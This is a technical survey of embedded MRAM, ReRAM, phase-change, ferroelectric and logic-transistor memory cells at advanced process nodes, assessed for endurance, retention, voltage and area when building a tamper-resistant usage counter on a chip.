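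Oh and colleagues also say that their memory writes 24 times faster than the flash-like type of MRAM, which would put the flash-like type's write time at about 2.4 microseconds. Even the flash-like type writes a word faster than SuperFlash, and it needs no erase. A counter can therefore survive a sudden power cut with a much smaller capacitor to power its last write.

### Samsung's 8 nm memory

The most advanced embedded MRAM with a detailed public description is a 128-megabit automotive block on Samsung's 8 nm process. Nenni (2026), in *Advancing Automotive Memory*, gives a cell area of 0.017 square micrometers, about a third that of a 28 nm SuperFlash cell. The MRAM cells alone would cover about 2.3 square millimeters. Reads and writes worked from −40 to 150 °C, and reads took as little as 8 nanoseconds under worst-case conditions.

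Packing the junctions this closely made short circuits more likely. Etching the magnetic stack leaves some of the removed metal on the sides of the junction, and a thin trail of it across the barrier is enough to short the cell. Samsung changed the integration process to reduce defects, and the median share of shorted bits fell below one per million.

The heat of the later wiring steps, which is greater at advanced nodes, reduced the read margin. It makes atoms migrate within the junction, which brings the two resistances closer together, so the sense amplifier misreads more bits. Samsung adjusted the composition of the free layer to tolerate the heat better. With the new stack, heating improved the crystal structure of the magnesium oxide and widened the resistance gap. Better patterning also greatly reduced the current leaking between neighboring cells. Read failures fell to the parts-per-million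 level, even at high temperature. One part per million of 128 megabits is 134 bits, so the memory still needs error correction.

The third problem was that better retention makes a cell harder to write. Automotive specifications often require more than 20 years of retention at high temperature. If the temperature is 150 °C and fewer than one bit in a million may flip, *D* has to be about 55 at that temperature and the barrier about 2.0 electronvolts. A cell with that barrier is hard to write, especially in the cold, when switching takes more current.

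Switching from parallel to antiparallel is harder than switching back, and the fixed magnetic layers affect how much harder. Samsung's engineers tuned those layers to the degree of asymmetry that gave the fewest errors overall. They also made the current transfer spin more efficiently and reduced the extra current needed at low temperatures. Write errors and retention errors both fell below one per million. Nenni gives no endurance figure, which a designer of a usage counter would also want.

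### From 28 nm to 5 nm at Samsung

Samsung began mass production of embedded MRAM in March 2019 on a 28 nm FD-SOI process (Samsung, 2019). Its next version, at 14 nm, replaces planar transistors with FinFETs. MRAM-Info's *Samsung on track to start 14 nm eMRAM production* reports that this version takes up 33% less area and has a read cycle 2.6 times faster than the 28 nm version. Samsung planned to have it ready for mass production by the end of 2024.

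A process that a company calls nearly complete can still be far from production. In May 2024, Samsung's foundry vice president Jung Ki-tae said that the company had finished its 14 nm MRAM process and almost finished its 8 nm one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next-Generation Memory Combining Advantages of DRAM and NAND*. Samsung didn't announce 8 nm yields good enough for mass production until nearly two years later, as Mertens (2026) reported in April 2026 in *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*.

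Samsung (2023) projected that MRAM at 8 nm would be 30% denser and 33% faster than at 14 nm. The announced 8 nm memory writes 62.5% faster but is only 11.5% denser. The two speed figures may measure different things, but the density shortfall suggests that MRAM cells are harder to shrink than Samsung expected.

*삼성 파운드리, DUV 쓰는 8나노 공정 '8LPU' 2세대 내놓는다* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the underlying logic process dates from 2017 and is Samsung's last generation that does not need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the costly exposure equipment used to make 5 nm and later chips. MRAM therefore reached it about nine years after its introduction. An improved version of the process is due by the end of 2026 for AI microcontrollers and for the zone controllers that each run one area of a car.

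In May 2026, the chip design company SEMIFIVE and the Chinese developer ICY Tech announced the tape-out of a processor for running AI models locally, with embedded MRAM on Samsung's 8 nm process, 8LPU. Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve 8nm eMRAM Edge AI SoC Tape-Out* (2026) lists robots, PCs and cars among the intended uses. Mertens (2026), in *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech succesfully tape out a next-gen Edge AI SoC*, describes ICY Tech's MRAM technology as including circuits that perform matrix-vector multiplication within the memory. The tape-out shows that a customer was willing to commit a design to 8 nm MRAM, but it doesn't show that the chip works, because a tape-out comes before manufacturing.

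A month later, Samsung engineers presented what they called the first 5 nm embedded MRAM. Their abstract in the IEEE/JSAP Symposium on VLSI Technology & Circuits' *2026 Technical Program* describes a cell with two transistors and one junction, instead of the usual one of each. The second transistor probably helps supply the write current, but it takes up area. The main obstacles were printing such small features, keeping the insulators intact and stopping leakage between cells. The engineers changed the junction and the manufacturing process together, which raised the resistance gap and the breakdown voltage by 15% each and cut leakage along the bit lines (the wires that carry the read current) by a factor of more than a million.

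The 5 nm devices had no hard read or write failures, kept a good read margin from −40 to 150 °C and met the raw error rate that automotive use requires. According to the abstract, the work is aimed at AEC-Q100, the car industry's standard set of reliability tests for chips. The test devices met one of its error targets, but a product still has to pass the full qualification.

Samsung appears to be planning 5 nm production for 2027. Its 2023 announcement gives that date, as do KED Global's *Samsung eyes next-generation 5 nm eMRAM auto chip by 2027* and The Asia Business Daily, and DIGITIMES's *Samsung scales MRAM to 8nm, setting 5nm showdown with TSMC in 2027* repeated it in April 2026. Mertens's April article on Samsung gives the end of 2027 in its headline but the end of 2026 in its text, which describes the 2026 date as on track with earlier plans. Since the earlier plans all give 2027,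 the 2026 date looks like a slip. It would also be implausibly early, since a Korean report from June 2026, cited in *Samsung reportedly moves closer to 5nm-class MRAM as TSMC advances its roadmap* (Wang, 2026), said that Samsung had only then secured the key technology for the cell.

### TSMC and the other makers

Samsung has demonstrated MRAM at a smaller node than TSMC, but TSMC is ahead in qualified FinFET products. *TSMC to develop 5 nm MRAM technology in Europe* (Mertens, 2025) reports that TSMC's 22 nm MRAM was already in production in May 2025 and that its 16 nm version was ready for customers to verify. TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that the 16 nm version passed automotive qualification that year, with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million write cycles. The 16 nm version is now available to customers.

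In the same annual report, TSMC says it is developing two more versions, an automotive-grade one at 12 nm and a "high-speed" one at 5 nm. It hopes they will support applications including data centers, cars, consumer electronics and industrial equipment, but gives no production date for either. TSMC also says its MRAM keeps its data through solder reflow, the brief heating that attaches a packaged chip to a circuit board. A factory could therefore write a serial number or secret key into the memory before mounting the chip.

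NXP, a Dutch maker of car chips, began working with TSMC on 16 nm MRAM in 2023. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the two companies had introduced automotive chips that use it. The roadmap describes most other commercial embedded MRAM and resistive memory as 20 nm-class. Renesas, for example, builds its RA8P1 microcontrollers on TSMC's 22 nm process with up to one megabyte of MRAM.

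GlobalFoundries chose 22 nm FD-SOI for its embedded MRAM. Tech Design Forum's *IEDM shows progress on embedded eMRAM* describes an early version, intended for car controllers, that the company tested to a million write cycles. MRAM-Info's *Embedded MRAM* reports that GlobalFoundries now offers MRAM it calls ready for Auto Grade 1, which covers parts for ambient temperatures of up to 125 °C. Intel also presented MRAM on its 22 nm FinFET process at the IEDM conference that Tech Design Forum covered, so MRAM on FinFET processes is not a recent idea.

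| Embedded MRAM | Write cycles | Retention or temperature range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 22 nm (Tech Design Forum; status from MRAM-Info) | 1 million tested | meant for Auto Grade 1 | available |
| TSMC 16 nm (TSMC) | over 1 million | automotive grade | qualified in 2025 |
| Samsung 14 nm, RAM type (Oh and colleagues) | 1 trillion | 10 years at 150 °C | conference result |
| Samsung 8 nm (Nenni; status from Mertens) | not stated | −40 to 150 °C | yields fit for production, April 2026 |
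| Samsung 5 nm (IEEE/JSAP Symposium on VLSI Technology & Circuits) | not stated | −40 to 150 °C | test devices, June 2026 |

Nearly all of these figures come from the manufacturers. If they are accurate, the million-cycle rating is ten times the endurance of SST's 28 nm flash, but it is still not enough for every counter. A count that advances once a minute changes its lowest bit 2.6 million times in five years. That would exceed the rating if the count were kept in a single word, but it is well within the limit of the 64-word ring. A count that advances every second would need a ring of about 160 words, or 6,400 bits. With the endurance Oh and colleagues report, a count in a single word could advance every millisecond for five years and use about a sixth of the word's life. The type of MRAM a foundry offers therefore matters to a counter designer as well as the node.

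### Permanent bits in a magnetic array

Renesas made some of the bits in its 22 nm memory one-time programmable by deliberately breaking down the thin magnesium oxide that limits a junction's endurance. A voltage well above the normal write level causes this breakdown, the same fault that Samsung worked to eliminate at 8 nm, and leaves a permanent conducting path through the oxide. The resistance drops below that of even the parallel state, so a suitable reading circuit can distinguish a broken junction from an intact one.

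Breaking junctions suits a usage counter because the count cannot physically go down, whereas a rewritable counter relies on its control circuit to prevent decreases. Neither reversing the current nor applying a magnet rebuilds the oxide in a broken junction. An attacker who controlled the write circuit could break more junctions, but that would only raise the count.

A chip could also hold far more of these bits than the tens or hundreds of spare eFuses that Petrie's licensing scheme relies on. At the density Oh and colleagues report for their 14 nm memory, the 44,000 one-time bits needed to count hours for five years would occupy about 0.002 square millimeters. Counting minutes would take 2.6 million bits and roughly 0.14 square millimeters. Both areas are probably underestimates, because breaking a junction takes more voltage than writing it, so the cells may need stronger transistors.

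A designer could also combine rewritable and one-time-programmable bits. Ordinary MRAM words would hold the live count, and the controller would break one junction every hour to record a permanent minimum. Someone who reset the rewritable words could then hide at most an hour of use. The controller would have to draw the breakdown voltage from a source the owner cannot disable, or check after each attempt that the junction had broken. Otherwise the owner could stop the permanent count by cutting off that voltage, a weakness shared by the antifuse counter in Petrie's off-switch design.

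### Spin-orbit torque

Spin-orbit torque MRAM (SOT-MRAM) writes a cell by passing current sideways through a metal strip under the free layer instead of through the junction. Inside the strip, electrons with opposite spins drift to opposite surfaces, and those that collect beneath the free layer flip its magnetization. Only the small read current crosses the oxide, so writing no longer wears it out, and switching can be faster.

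The drawback is size, because a conventional SOT cell has separate read and write paths, each with its own transistor. Some designs also need a magnetic field to make the free layer switch in the right direction. At a conference in December 2025, TSMC showed a version that works without a field and has a 48% smaller cell and a 25% lower switching current. In June 2026, TSMC researchers and their partners replaced both transistors with two-terminal switches placed in the wiring. This prototype was still working after a billion writes, when the researchers ended the test.

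The best STT-MRAM already lasts long enough for a usage counter, so endurance alone would not justify waiting for SOT-MRAM. The wiring-level switches are more interesting here because, if they become practical, the whole storage cell could sit above the silicon, and only the surrounding read and write circuits would have to be redesigned for each new transistor.

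## How do embedded ReRAM, phase-change and ferroelectric memory work, and how far have they scaled?

ReRAM stores each bit as high or low resistance in a thin insulating film. Like MRAM, it sits in the wiring above the transistors, but costs less to add. TSMC, which calls it RRAM, qualified a 12 nm version for consumer products in 2025. Moving to smaller nodes is difficult mainly because writing a cell takes roughly one to three volts, while the fastest transistors at those nodes run on less than one. Phase-change and ferroelectric memory can also go in the wiring, but they have reached only 18 nm and 22 nm, respectively.

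### How a ReRAM cell works

A ReRAM cell is a metal-oxide film between two electrodes, in series with a transistor that selects it. TechInsights' *TSMC vs. Fujitsu* identifies the film as hafnium oxide in TSMC's chips and tantalum oxide in Fujitsu's. A new film barely conducts. Before the cell can store anything, the maker must apply a relatively high voltage once to grow a conducting filament through the oxide, a step called forming.

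Kaniselvan, Portner and colleagues (2025), in *Electroforming Kinetics in HfOx/Ti RRAM*, simulated forming atom by atom in a cell with a titanium layer on top of the hafnium oxide. The voltage pulls oxygen atoms out of the oxide and into the titanium, which traps them. Each missing atom leaves a positively charged vacancy, and the vacancies drift across the film and collect at the opposite electrode. A cluster that extends further than its neighbors distorts the electric field, which speeds up the cluster's growth until it bridges the film. The current then jumps, and the circuit has to limit it to keep the oxide from breaking down permanently.

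Reversing the voltage pushes some oxygen back into one end of the filament and opens a small gap. This operation, called reset, puts the cell in its high-resistance state. The set operation closes the gap with a voltage in the original direction. Most of the filament stays in place, so set and reset usually need less voltage than forming.

Resistance measurements support the idea that almost all the current in a formed cell flows through one narrow path. Kaniselvan and colleagues made square cells from 170 nm to 1.57 micrometers on a side, an 85-fold range in area. Before forming, the cells' conductance increased in proportion to their area. After forming, all the cells had nearly the same low resistance.

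To read the cell, the circuit applies a small voltage and compares the current with a reference. WikiChip's *Intel Expands 22FFL With Production-Ready RRAM and MRAM on FinFET* gives typical resistances for Intel's ReRAM: 3 to 7 kilohms in the low-resistance state and 20 to 40 kilohms in the high-resistance state. At 0.1 volts, a cell in the middle of each range would pass about 20 microamps in the low-resistance state and 3 microamps in the high-resistance state. That sixfold difference is easier to detect than the twofold to threefold difference in MRAM.

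### Why no two writes are alike

A filament forms through the random movement of individual atoms. Kaniselvan and colleagues simulated filament formation five times in the same block of oxide, changing only the random numbers. The filament tended to grow in the same place, because some paths through the disordered film are easier than others, but the current rose at a different voltage each time. In a real array, the arrangement of atoms also differs from cell to cell.

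The variation continues after forming. In *Variability in Resistive Memories*, Roldán, Miranda and colleagues (2024) show a hafnium oxide cell whose high-resistance state varied more than its low-resistance state as it switched 3,000 times. They attribute this to differences in the width of the gap that each reset opens. In a longer test of 100,000 cycles, the currents in the two states stayed more than a factor of ten apart, although their ratio shrank slightly.

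The low-resistance state varies because the narrowest part of the filament may contain only a few vacancies. If their number varies randomly, it typically fluctuates by about 10% around an average of 100, but by about 30% around an average of 10. Consistent with this, a 2020 overview, *Resistive Random Access Memory (RRAM)*, reports that the spread gets worse when the circuit allows less current during a set. More current makes a thicker and more repeatable filament, but supplying it requires a wider transistor.

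### Checking and correcting each write

A ReRAM controller corrects for this spread by reading cells back as it writes them. *EMBER* (Levy, Upton and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for a memory block of three million cells on TSMC's 40 nm process. The controller first sends set pulses to the cells in a word that conduct too little. It reads them after each pulse and sends a stronger or longer one to those that haven't passed the threshold. It then uses reset pulses in the same way on cells that conduct too much. The two stages alternate until every cell is within its target range or the controller reaches a maximum number of pulses. A usage counter would have to treat a cell still outside its range at that limit as worn out.

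A cell can pass this check and still drift afterward as its atoms settle. Levy and colleagues therefore made the target ranges for writing narrower than those for reading, and chose them from measurements taken about three hours after a write. With one bit per cell, fewer than six bits in 10,000 were wrong in unworn cells.

That error rate is too high for a counter without error correction. The ring described earlier uses 40-bit words, with 28 bits for the count and 12 check bits. At six errors in 10,000 bits, about 2.4% of the words would have at least one wrong bit. Twelve check bits are enough to correct any two errors in a word of this length, and only about two words in a million would have three or more.

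Using all the check bits for correction, however, would let about one in five random 40-bit patterns pass as valid or correctable words. The controller uses the same bits to recognize a word that a power cut left half-written, so a ReRAM counter needs either more check bits than the ring allows for or a second copy of each word.

At the speed Levy and colleagues report, writing a 48-bit word takes about four microseconds and 19 nanojoules, so a small capacitor could finish the last write after a power cut. According to Infineon's *RRAM Resistive Ram*, the controller can also overwrite old data without an erase command.

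### Endurance and retention

ReRAM wears out because the filament loses oxygen. In Intel's cells, according to WikiChip, each cycle leaves a little more oxygen in the metal layer beside the oxide, so the next reset needs more current to reach the high-resistance state. The cell fails when its transistor can no longer supply that current. Intel put the limit at about 10,000 cycles, and Levy and colleagues measured about the same for their 40 nm block. TSMC says its 22 nm version passed a 100,000-cycle qualification in 2025. According to SemiWiki, ReRAM is usually specified for 10,000 to a million cycles, commonly with no limit on reads.

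Limited endurance makes a ReRAM counter somewhat larger but doesn't rule it out. At 10,000 cycles, a single word could store a count updated daily for five years, and the 64-word ring could store one updated hourly for the same period. At 100,000 cycles, ReRAM could match the update rate of SST's 28 nm flash, up to once a minute with the ring. Updating the count every second at that rating would take a ring of about 1,600 words, or 64,000 bits. At Intel's cell size, those cells would occupy 0.003 square millimeters, and a block as fast as Levy and colleagues' could read them all in about 32 microseconds at power-on.

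A small counter might also outlast the official rating, which has to cover the weakest cells in an array of many millions. SemiWiki describes a 22 nm MRAM from TSMC that withstands 100,000 writes in a 32-megabit code memory but a million in a one-megabit data memory. ReRAM may have a similar margin, but a designer would have to test for it.

Retention depends more on the version of the cell. Intel rated its densest ReRAM cell for use up to 85 °C and offered one a third larger for use up to 105 °C. An accelerator's counter would probably need the larger cell. Infineon advertises 20 years of retention but does not say at what temperature. It also describes ReRAM as tolerant of magnetic fields, which would remove one concern about an MRAM counter in a chip held by a hostile owner.

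### Forming and write voltages

Logic transistors on FinFET processes typically run on about 0.7 to 0.8 volts. Published ReRAM voltages are higher and vary with the materials.

| ReRAM cell | Forming | Set | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium oxide with a conductive metal oxide (*Hardware Implementation of Ring Oscillator Networks Coupled by BEOL Integrated ReRAM* (2025)) | 2.84 V on average | 1.6 V, partial | −2.3 V, partial |
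| Hafnium oxide (Roldán and colleagues) | not stated | sweep to 1.1 V | sweep to −1.4 V |
| Tantalum oxide, Intel (WikiChip) | about 1.5 V | not stated | not stated |

Some cells need more than the average forming voltage of 2.84 volts, which was measured on 25 cells with a standard deviation of 0.13 volts. If the voltages are normally distributed, the highest forming voltage would be about 3.3 volts in a 2,560-bit ring and about 3.5 volts among three million cells. The 40 nm block that Levy and colleagues built has a 3.3-volt supply for its write circuits and a 0.9-volt supply for its logic.

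These voltages are much lower than the roughly ten volts flash needs, but still too high for the thin gate oxide of a FinFET logic transistor. The write path has to use the thicker-oxide transistors that foundries provide for a chip's external connections. At FinFET nodes, these transistors are commonly rated for 1.8 volts or less. Intel put a four-fin high-voltage transistor in every cell. WikiChip estimated that the cells were two to three times larger than the process should allow and suggested that Intel had chosen a simple layout for a first design. The large transistors probably also added to the cell size.

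Scaling worsens the voltage mismatch because newer transistors tolerate less voltage, while Kaniselvan and colleagues note that smaller ReRAM cells need more voltage to form. One likely reason is that a filament starts at a weak spot in the oxide, and a small cell has fewer of them.

Changing the film can lower the forming voltage. Kaniselvan and colleagues found that hafnium oxide with less oxygen, and therefore more initial vacancies, formed at a noticeably lower voltage than standard hafnium oxide. It leaked about 100 times more current before forming, but afterward the two films had indistinguishable low resistances. Heating the cell during forming is another option.

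Since forming happens only once, a factory tester could also supply the voltage from outside the chip. The chip would then not need a pump for forming, but the transistors in the path would still have to withstand the voltage, and every later write would still need a voltage above the logic supply. Forming also takes up tester time. TSMC lists a 2019 design for a two-megabit memory at 40 nm that cuts forming time by 85%, which lowers the cost of testing but not the forming voltage.

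ReRAM chips are already on sale, so Kaniselvan and colleagues' claim that forming prevents ReRAM's adoption in commercial products is too strong, but it reasonably describes the problem at smaller nodes.

A counter could also use forming. A reset breaks the filament but doesn't restore the original film, so a suitable read circuit could probably tell a formed cell from an unused one. A controller could then count by forming one unused cell at a time, much as the MRAM counter described earlier breaks junctions. But the chip would have to be able to produce the forming voltage, the highest a ReRAM cell needs, throughout its working life.

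### Why ReRAM is cheaper than MRAM

An MRAM junction is a stack of many magnetic and nonmagnetic films, some only a few atoms thick, and making it requires specialized deposition and etching equipment. A ReRAM cell needs little more than an oxide, a metal layer to take up oxygen and two electrodes. The oxide can be hafnium oxide, which chip factories already use as the insulator in high-k metal gates.

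Mask count probably explains little of the difference. SemiWiki reports two to five added masks for STT-MRAM, and Intel used the same cell layout between the same metal layers for both memories, which suggests similar mask counts. The saving more likely comes from simpler films and equipment.

TSMC's annual report describes ReRAM as a low-cost memory for price-sensitive connected devices and MRAM as the product for more demanding specifications. An accelerator maker would care more about which memory the foundry offers on the process it needs than about the price difference.

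### How far foundries have taken ReRAM

TSMC now produces ReRAM in volume at 40 nm, 28 nm and 22 nm. Early production at 40 nm began at the end of 2017 and volume production in 2021, according to DIGITIMES's *Infineon to use TSMC 28nm RRAM technology for next-generation automotive MCU*. TechInsights' *TSMC’s Embedded Resistive Random-access Memory (eReRAM) Technology* identifies TSMC's ReRAM in two products, a Nordic wireless chip with 12 megabits and an STMicroelectronics chip with 256 kilobits.

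Cars are a harder test because of the heat and the low tolerance for failure. Signal Integrity Journal's *Infineon and TSMC to Introduce RRAM Technology for Automotive AURIX TC4x* reports that Infineon chose ReRAM for its next family of car controllers. Most microcontrollers still relied on flash at the time. Clarke's *Infineon’s microcontrollers to go RRAM with TSMC* adds that the process was 28 nm and that customers were due to receive samples before the end of 2023. Infineon now says its latest automotive microcontrollers use ReRAM.

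The 12 nm version matters most for scaling because it brings TSMC's ReRAM to FinFETs. It has passed consumer-grade qualification, and automotive qualification is under way. The automotive result will be more informative for accelerators because the memory would sit on or near a hot die. Flaherty (2025), in *TSMC looks to 5nm MRAM, plans first European design centre*, described a 6 nm version as planned. TSMC states in its annual report for 2025 that development has begun, but gives no completion date.

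Intel reached FinFETs earlier, announcing in 2019 that both ReRAM and MRAM were ready for production on 22FFL, a 22 nm FinFET process, with more than 99.9% of bits working. The ReRAM could be read in 5 nanoseconds at 0.7 volts, but writing took up to 10 microseconds. FinFETs therefore don't rule out ReRAM, although a 22 nm process leaves more room for high-voltage transistors than a 6 nm one.

Weebit Nano, an Israeli company, licenses ReRAM designs to chipmakers including SkyWater, DB HiTek and onsemi. Its customers so far use older nodes. An announcement carried by TechPowerUp describes a test chip on DB HiTek's 130 nm process. Weebit's own development has reached 22 nm, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026), which describes computing in ReRAM at the most advanced nodes as a longer-term opportunity.

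TetraMem, a Silicon Valley company, makes chips that store an AI model's weights as intermediate resistance levels and compute inside the memory, which is more demanding than ordinary storage. In May 2026 it announced that a 22 nm version made by TSMC had passed initial tests. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports the October tape-out of a 12 nm successor designed to hold up to 64 million four-bit weights. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* describes the 12 nm process as FinFET.

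If the 12 nm chip works, the same cells should be easier to use in a counter, because a counter needs only two resistance levels. Levy and colleagues found that storing two bits per cell instead of one raised the error limit fivefold and cut the write speed by more than two-thirds.

| ReRAM process | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 40 nm | volume production since 2021 | DIGITIMES |
| TSMC 28 nm | volume production; qualified for cars | TSMC; Flaherty |
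| TSMC 22 nm | volume production; 100,000 cycles | TSMC |
| TSMC 12 nm | consumer grade qualified in 2025 | TSMC |
| TSMC 6 nm | in development | TSMC |
| Intel 22 nm FinFET | declared production-ready in 2019 | WikiChip |
| Weebit Nano 22 nm | in development | Jon Peddie Research |
| TetraMem 12 nm FinFET | tape-out in October 2026 | Peddie |

### Phase-change memory

A phase-change cell uses a film, usually an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium, that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. A short, strong current pulse writes the high-resistance state by melting a small region, which then cools too quickly to crystallize. A longer, weaker pulse warms the region enough for the crystal to grow back. Reading works as in ReRAM, by measuring resistance.

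STMicroelectronics has taken embedded phase-change memory furthest. It built the memory into car controllers on a 28 nm FD-SOI process and in 2024 announced an 18 nm FD-SOI version, developed with Samsung, for general-purpose microcontrollers.

Heat is the main obstacle for phase-change memory. The selecting transistor must deliver enough current to melt the film, but has less room at each new node. External heat also slowly crystallizes the disordered regions, which erases the data. STMicroelectronics adds extra germanium to its alloy to slow this, but such a cell would still be difficult to use in a hot AI accelerator.

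Repeated melting also wears out the film, and saving a count every minute in the 64-word ring would require memory rated for at least 41,000 writes. Both of STMicroelectronics' processes use flat transistors, so a foundry would also have to adapt the memory to FinFETs before an accelerator could use it. TSMC was exploring phase-change memory when DIGITIMES reported on the company's ReRAM work with Infineon, but TSMC's 2025 account of progress in emerging memory covers only ReRAM and MRAM.

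### Ferroelectric memory

A ferroelectric film contains charged atoms that can settle in either of two positions. An electric field moves them from one to the other, and they stay there after the field is removed. Ferroelectric RAM puts this film in a capacitor next to a transistor. To read a bit, the circuit applies a voltage that pushes the atoms toward one position and measures how much charge flows. Little charge flows if the atoms were already in that position.

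The charge depends on the capacitor's area, which has kept the cells large. In June, the French research institute CEA-Leti (2026) announced a 22 nm version with capacitors that extend upward instead of sideways. Design & Reuse's *CEA-Leti Scales Ferroelectric RAM to 22nm Node* gives a cell area of 0.047 square micrometers, about the same as Intel's ReRAM, and an operating voltage of 1.3 volts. This voltage is closer to the logic supply than most of the ReRAM voltages above, and the cell needs no forming step.

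In the working arrays, the capacitors are about four times as tall as they are wide. CEA-Leti also made separate capacitors 60 nm wide and about a micrometer tall, a height-to-width ratio of 17. The side wall of such a cylinder has 68 times the area of its base, so the capacitor can store far more charge than a flat one with the same footprint. But at advanced nodes, a capacitor this tall would have to pass through several of the thin wiring layers near the transistors.

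The taller capacitors also avoided "wake-up", a shift in electrical behavior during the first cycles that makes many ferroelectric memories unreliable. About 80% of the film had the crystal structure that stores data. This is probably because the narrow holes strain the film, but CEA-Leti is still studying the cause. The next step is to put these capacitors into dense arrays at 22 nm.

CEA-Leti's announcement gives no endurance figure to compare with the write budget. Older ferroelectric chips can survive around 10¹⁴ cycles, far more than any usage counter needs, but they use a different film, so that figure doesn't apply here.

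Reads count toward that total too, because reading a ferroelectric bit can erase it, and the controller then has to write the value back. An owner who cut the power between the read and the write-back could destroy the newest word in the ring and set the count back by one. The controller reads every word in the ring at power-on, so the owner could try this at each restart unless a capacitor held enough charge to finish the write-back.

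## Can a small counter be built from ordinary transistors at advanced nodes?

A usage counter needs at most a few thousand bits, so its cells can be large and slow without adding much to a chip's cost. Extra manufacturing steps are harder to justify for so few bits. Engineers have built rewritable cells from the standard parts of logic processes at 16, 14 and 7 nm. The best-documented type survived 10,000 rewrites at 14 nm, enough for an hourly count, but there seem to be no comparable results at 5 nm or below.

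Flash suppliers have tended to dismiss such cells. Tiwari, in *Role of Non-Volatile Memories in Automotive and IoT Markets*, calls one type a "poor man's multiple-time programmable non-volatile memory". This type has limited endurance, and its cells are too large to be cost-effective above about 16 kilobits. The 2,560-bit ring described earlier is less than a sixth of that size.

### Charge-trap transistors

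The hafnium oxide in a high-k gate has oxygen vacancies, which can trap electrons and raise the transistor's threshold voltage, as in a flash cell. Chip designers usually regard this as a nuisance because it makes transistors drift with use. A charge-trap transistor is an ordinary logic transistor that uses the same effect to store a bit.

Khan's UCLA thesis, *Charge Trap Transistors (CTT)* (2019), explains how to program a charge trap transistor. The circuit grounds the source and the substrate (the silicon below), then applies a pulse of about 1.8 to 2.0 volts to the gate and 1.3 to 1.6 volts to the drain, compared with a normal supply of about 0.9 volts. The drain voltage drives a large current that heats the channel, while the gate voltage pulls electrons into the hafnium oxide.

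The heat makes the stored bit last longer because electrons quickly fill the traps that hold them most firmly, which fill slowly at room temperature. When the pulse ends, the transistor cools within nanoseconds, before those electrons can escape. Khan tested 14 nm cells at high temperature and projects that they will lose less than 25% of their stored charge over ten years at 125 °C.

Erasing was harder. The conventional method applies a negative bias of more than 2.5 volts to the gate and grounds the other terminals. On 14 nm FinFETs, this removed less than half the charge after one second. Each cycle left some electrons behind, and the programmed and erased states became indistinguishable in fewer than 15 cycles.

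GlobalFoundries solved this by heating the transistor during erasing as well. The source, substrate and drain form a second, parasitic transistor, which can carry current through the silicon under the gate. The erase circuit switches it on while holding the gate at a lower voltage than the substrate. The current heats the cell while the field between gate and substrate pushes electrons out. The company calls this self-heating temperature-assisted erase, or STAR. It removes essentially all the charge within a millisecond.

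In *A Multi-Time Programmable Memory Technology in a Native 14nm FINFET Process*, Khan, Hunt-Schroeder and colleagues reported 1,500 cycles with STAR at 14 nm, with no narrowing of the gap between the two states. Khan later showed 10,000 cycles at 14 nm and about 3,000 at 7 nm. Repeated current pulses moved metal atoms in some source contacts, which caused random bit failures. Alternating the current's direction greatly reduced these failures, and a cell examined after 10,000 cycles showed no such contact damage. These results come from test hardware and are not a foundry's endurance rating.

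GlobalFoundries has sold a 1.5-megabit one-time programmable version at 14 nm. In an undated announcement on Design & Reuse, the company also offers a rewritable version on its 14 and 12 nm FinFET platforms, with no added masks. Twelve nanometers seems to be the smallest node at which anyone has marketed a rewritable memory of this kind. GlobalFoundries has the most experience with these cells, but it does not make chips at the newest nodes because it stopped developing its own 7 nm process in 2018.

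Other researchers have stored data in unmodified transistors on TSMC's 16 nm process, so the approach is not tied to one foundry. But a chip designer would need the foundry to approve and qualify the cell, because programming puts about twice the normal voltage on a logic transistor, which foundry rules ordinarily forbid.

### Floating gates from standard parts

A single-polysilicon cell, the type Tiwari describes, puts the parts of a floating-gate cell side by side instead of stacking them. The designer leaves an ordinary transistor's gate unconnected, so that it floats, and extends it over a separate region of silicon. A voltage on that region raises the floating gate's voltage through the insulator between them, so the region acts as the control gate.

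Researchers at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan have adapted the design to the metal gates used in FinFET processes. *P-channel Differential Multiple-Time Programmable Memory Cells by Laterally Coupled Floating Metal Gate* (Wang, Chien and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration with TSMC, presents a version that controls the floating gate from the side. *Twin mode NV logic gates for high speed computing system* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses floating metal gates at 16 nm to make logic gates whose function can be changed.

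*Design and optimization of multiple-time programmable memory cell* (Chuang, Lin and King, 2021) describes another 16 nm cell. Long metal contacts run beside the floating gate without touching it, and a voltage on them changes the gate's voltage. Part of the gate also lies over an n-well, a doped region of silicon that serves as the erase terminal. Lengthening the contacts strengthens their influence on the gate, which increases the read current and reduces leakage. The abstract reports good endurance but gives no number of cycles.

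Retention is the main doubt, because a single defect in the insulator can drain all of the gate's charge. The small floating-gate memories described earlier worked with oxides as thin as 4.8 nm, but the 1.8-volt transistors common on FinFET processes have oxides of only about 3 nm. According to an article on Design & Reuse, retention is also a problem with newer gate insulators, and the heat limits of modern processes leave little room for changes.

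Commercial versions use much older nodes. eMemory, a Taiwanese company that licenses memory designs, has verified a rewritable cell at 65 nm, according to Design & Reuse's *eMemory's Embedded MTP Solution Passes Verification in 65nm Process Node*. eMemory specifies more than ten years of retention after 1,000 writes for another version, on a 180 nm TSMC process.

eMemory (2025) announced that NeoFuse, its one-time programmable memory, had qualified on TSMC's 3 nm N3P process in blocks of up to 4,096 words of 40 bits, or about 164,000 bits. A counter that used one bit every hour would need about 44,000 bits over five years, so the largest block has more than three times as many as required. The counter would work only if the chip can program the bits in the field. The qualification also shows that an outside memory designer can get a cell approved on a leading logic process.

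### Filaments in gates and vias

Every high-k transistor contains the kind of thin oxide that a ReRAM cell needs. *1Kbit FinFET Dielectric (FIND) RRAM in pure 16nm FinFET CMOS logic process* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes a one-kilobit array that uses this oxide and needs no added masks or process steps. One FinFET selects the cell, and the filament forms in the gate insulator of another. The electric field concentrates at the corners of the fin, which reduces the voltage needed to set the cell.

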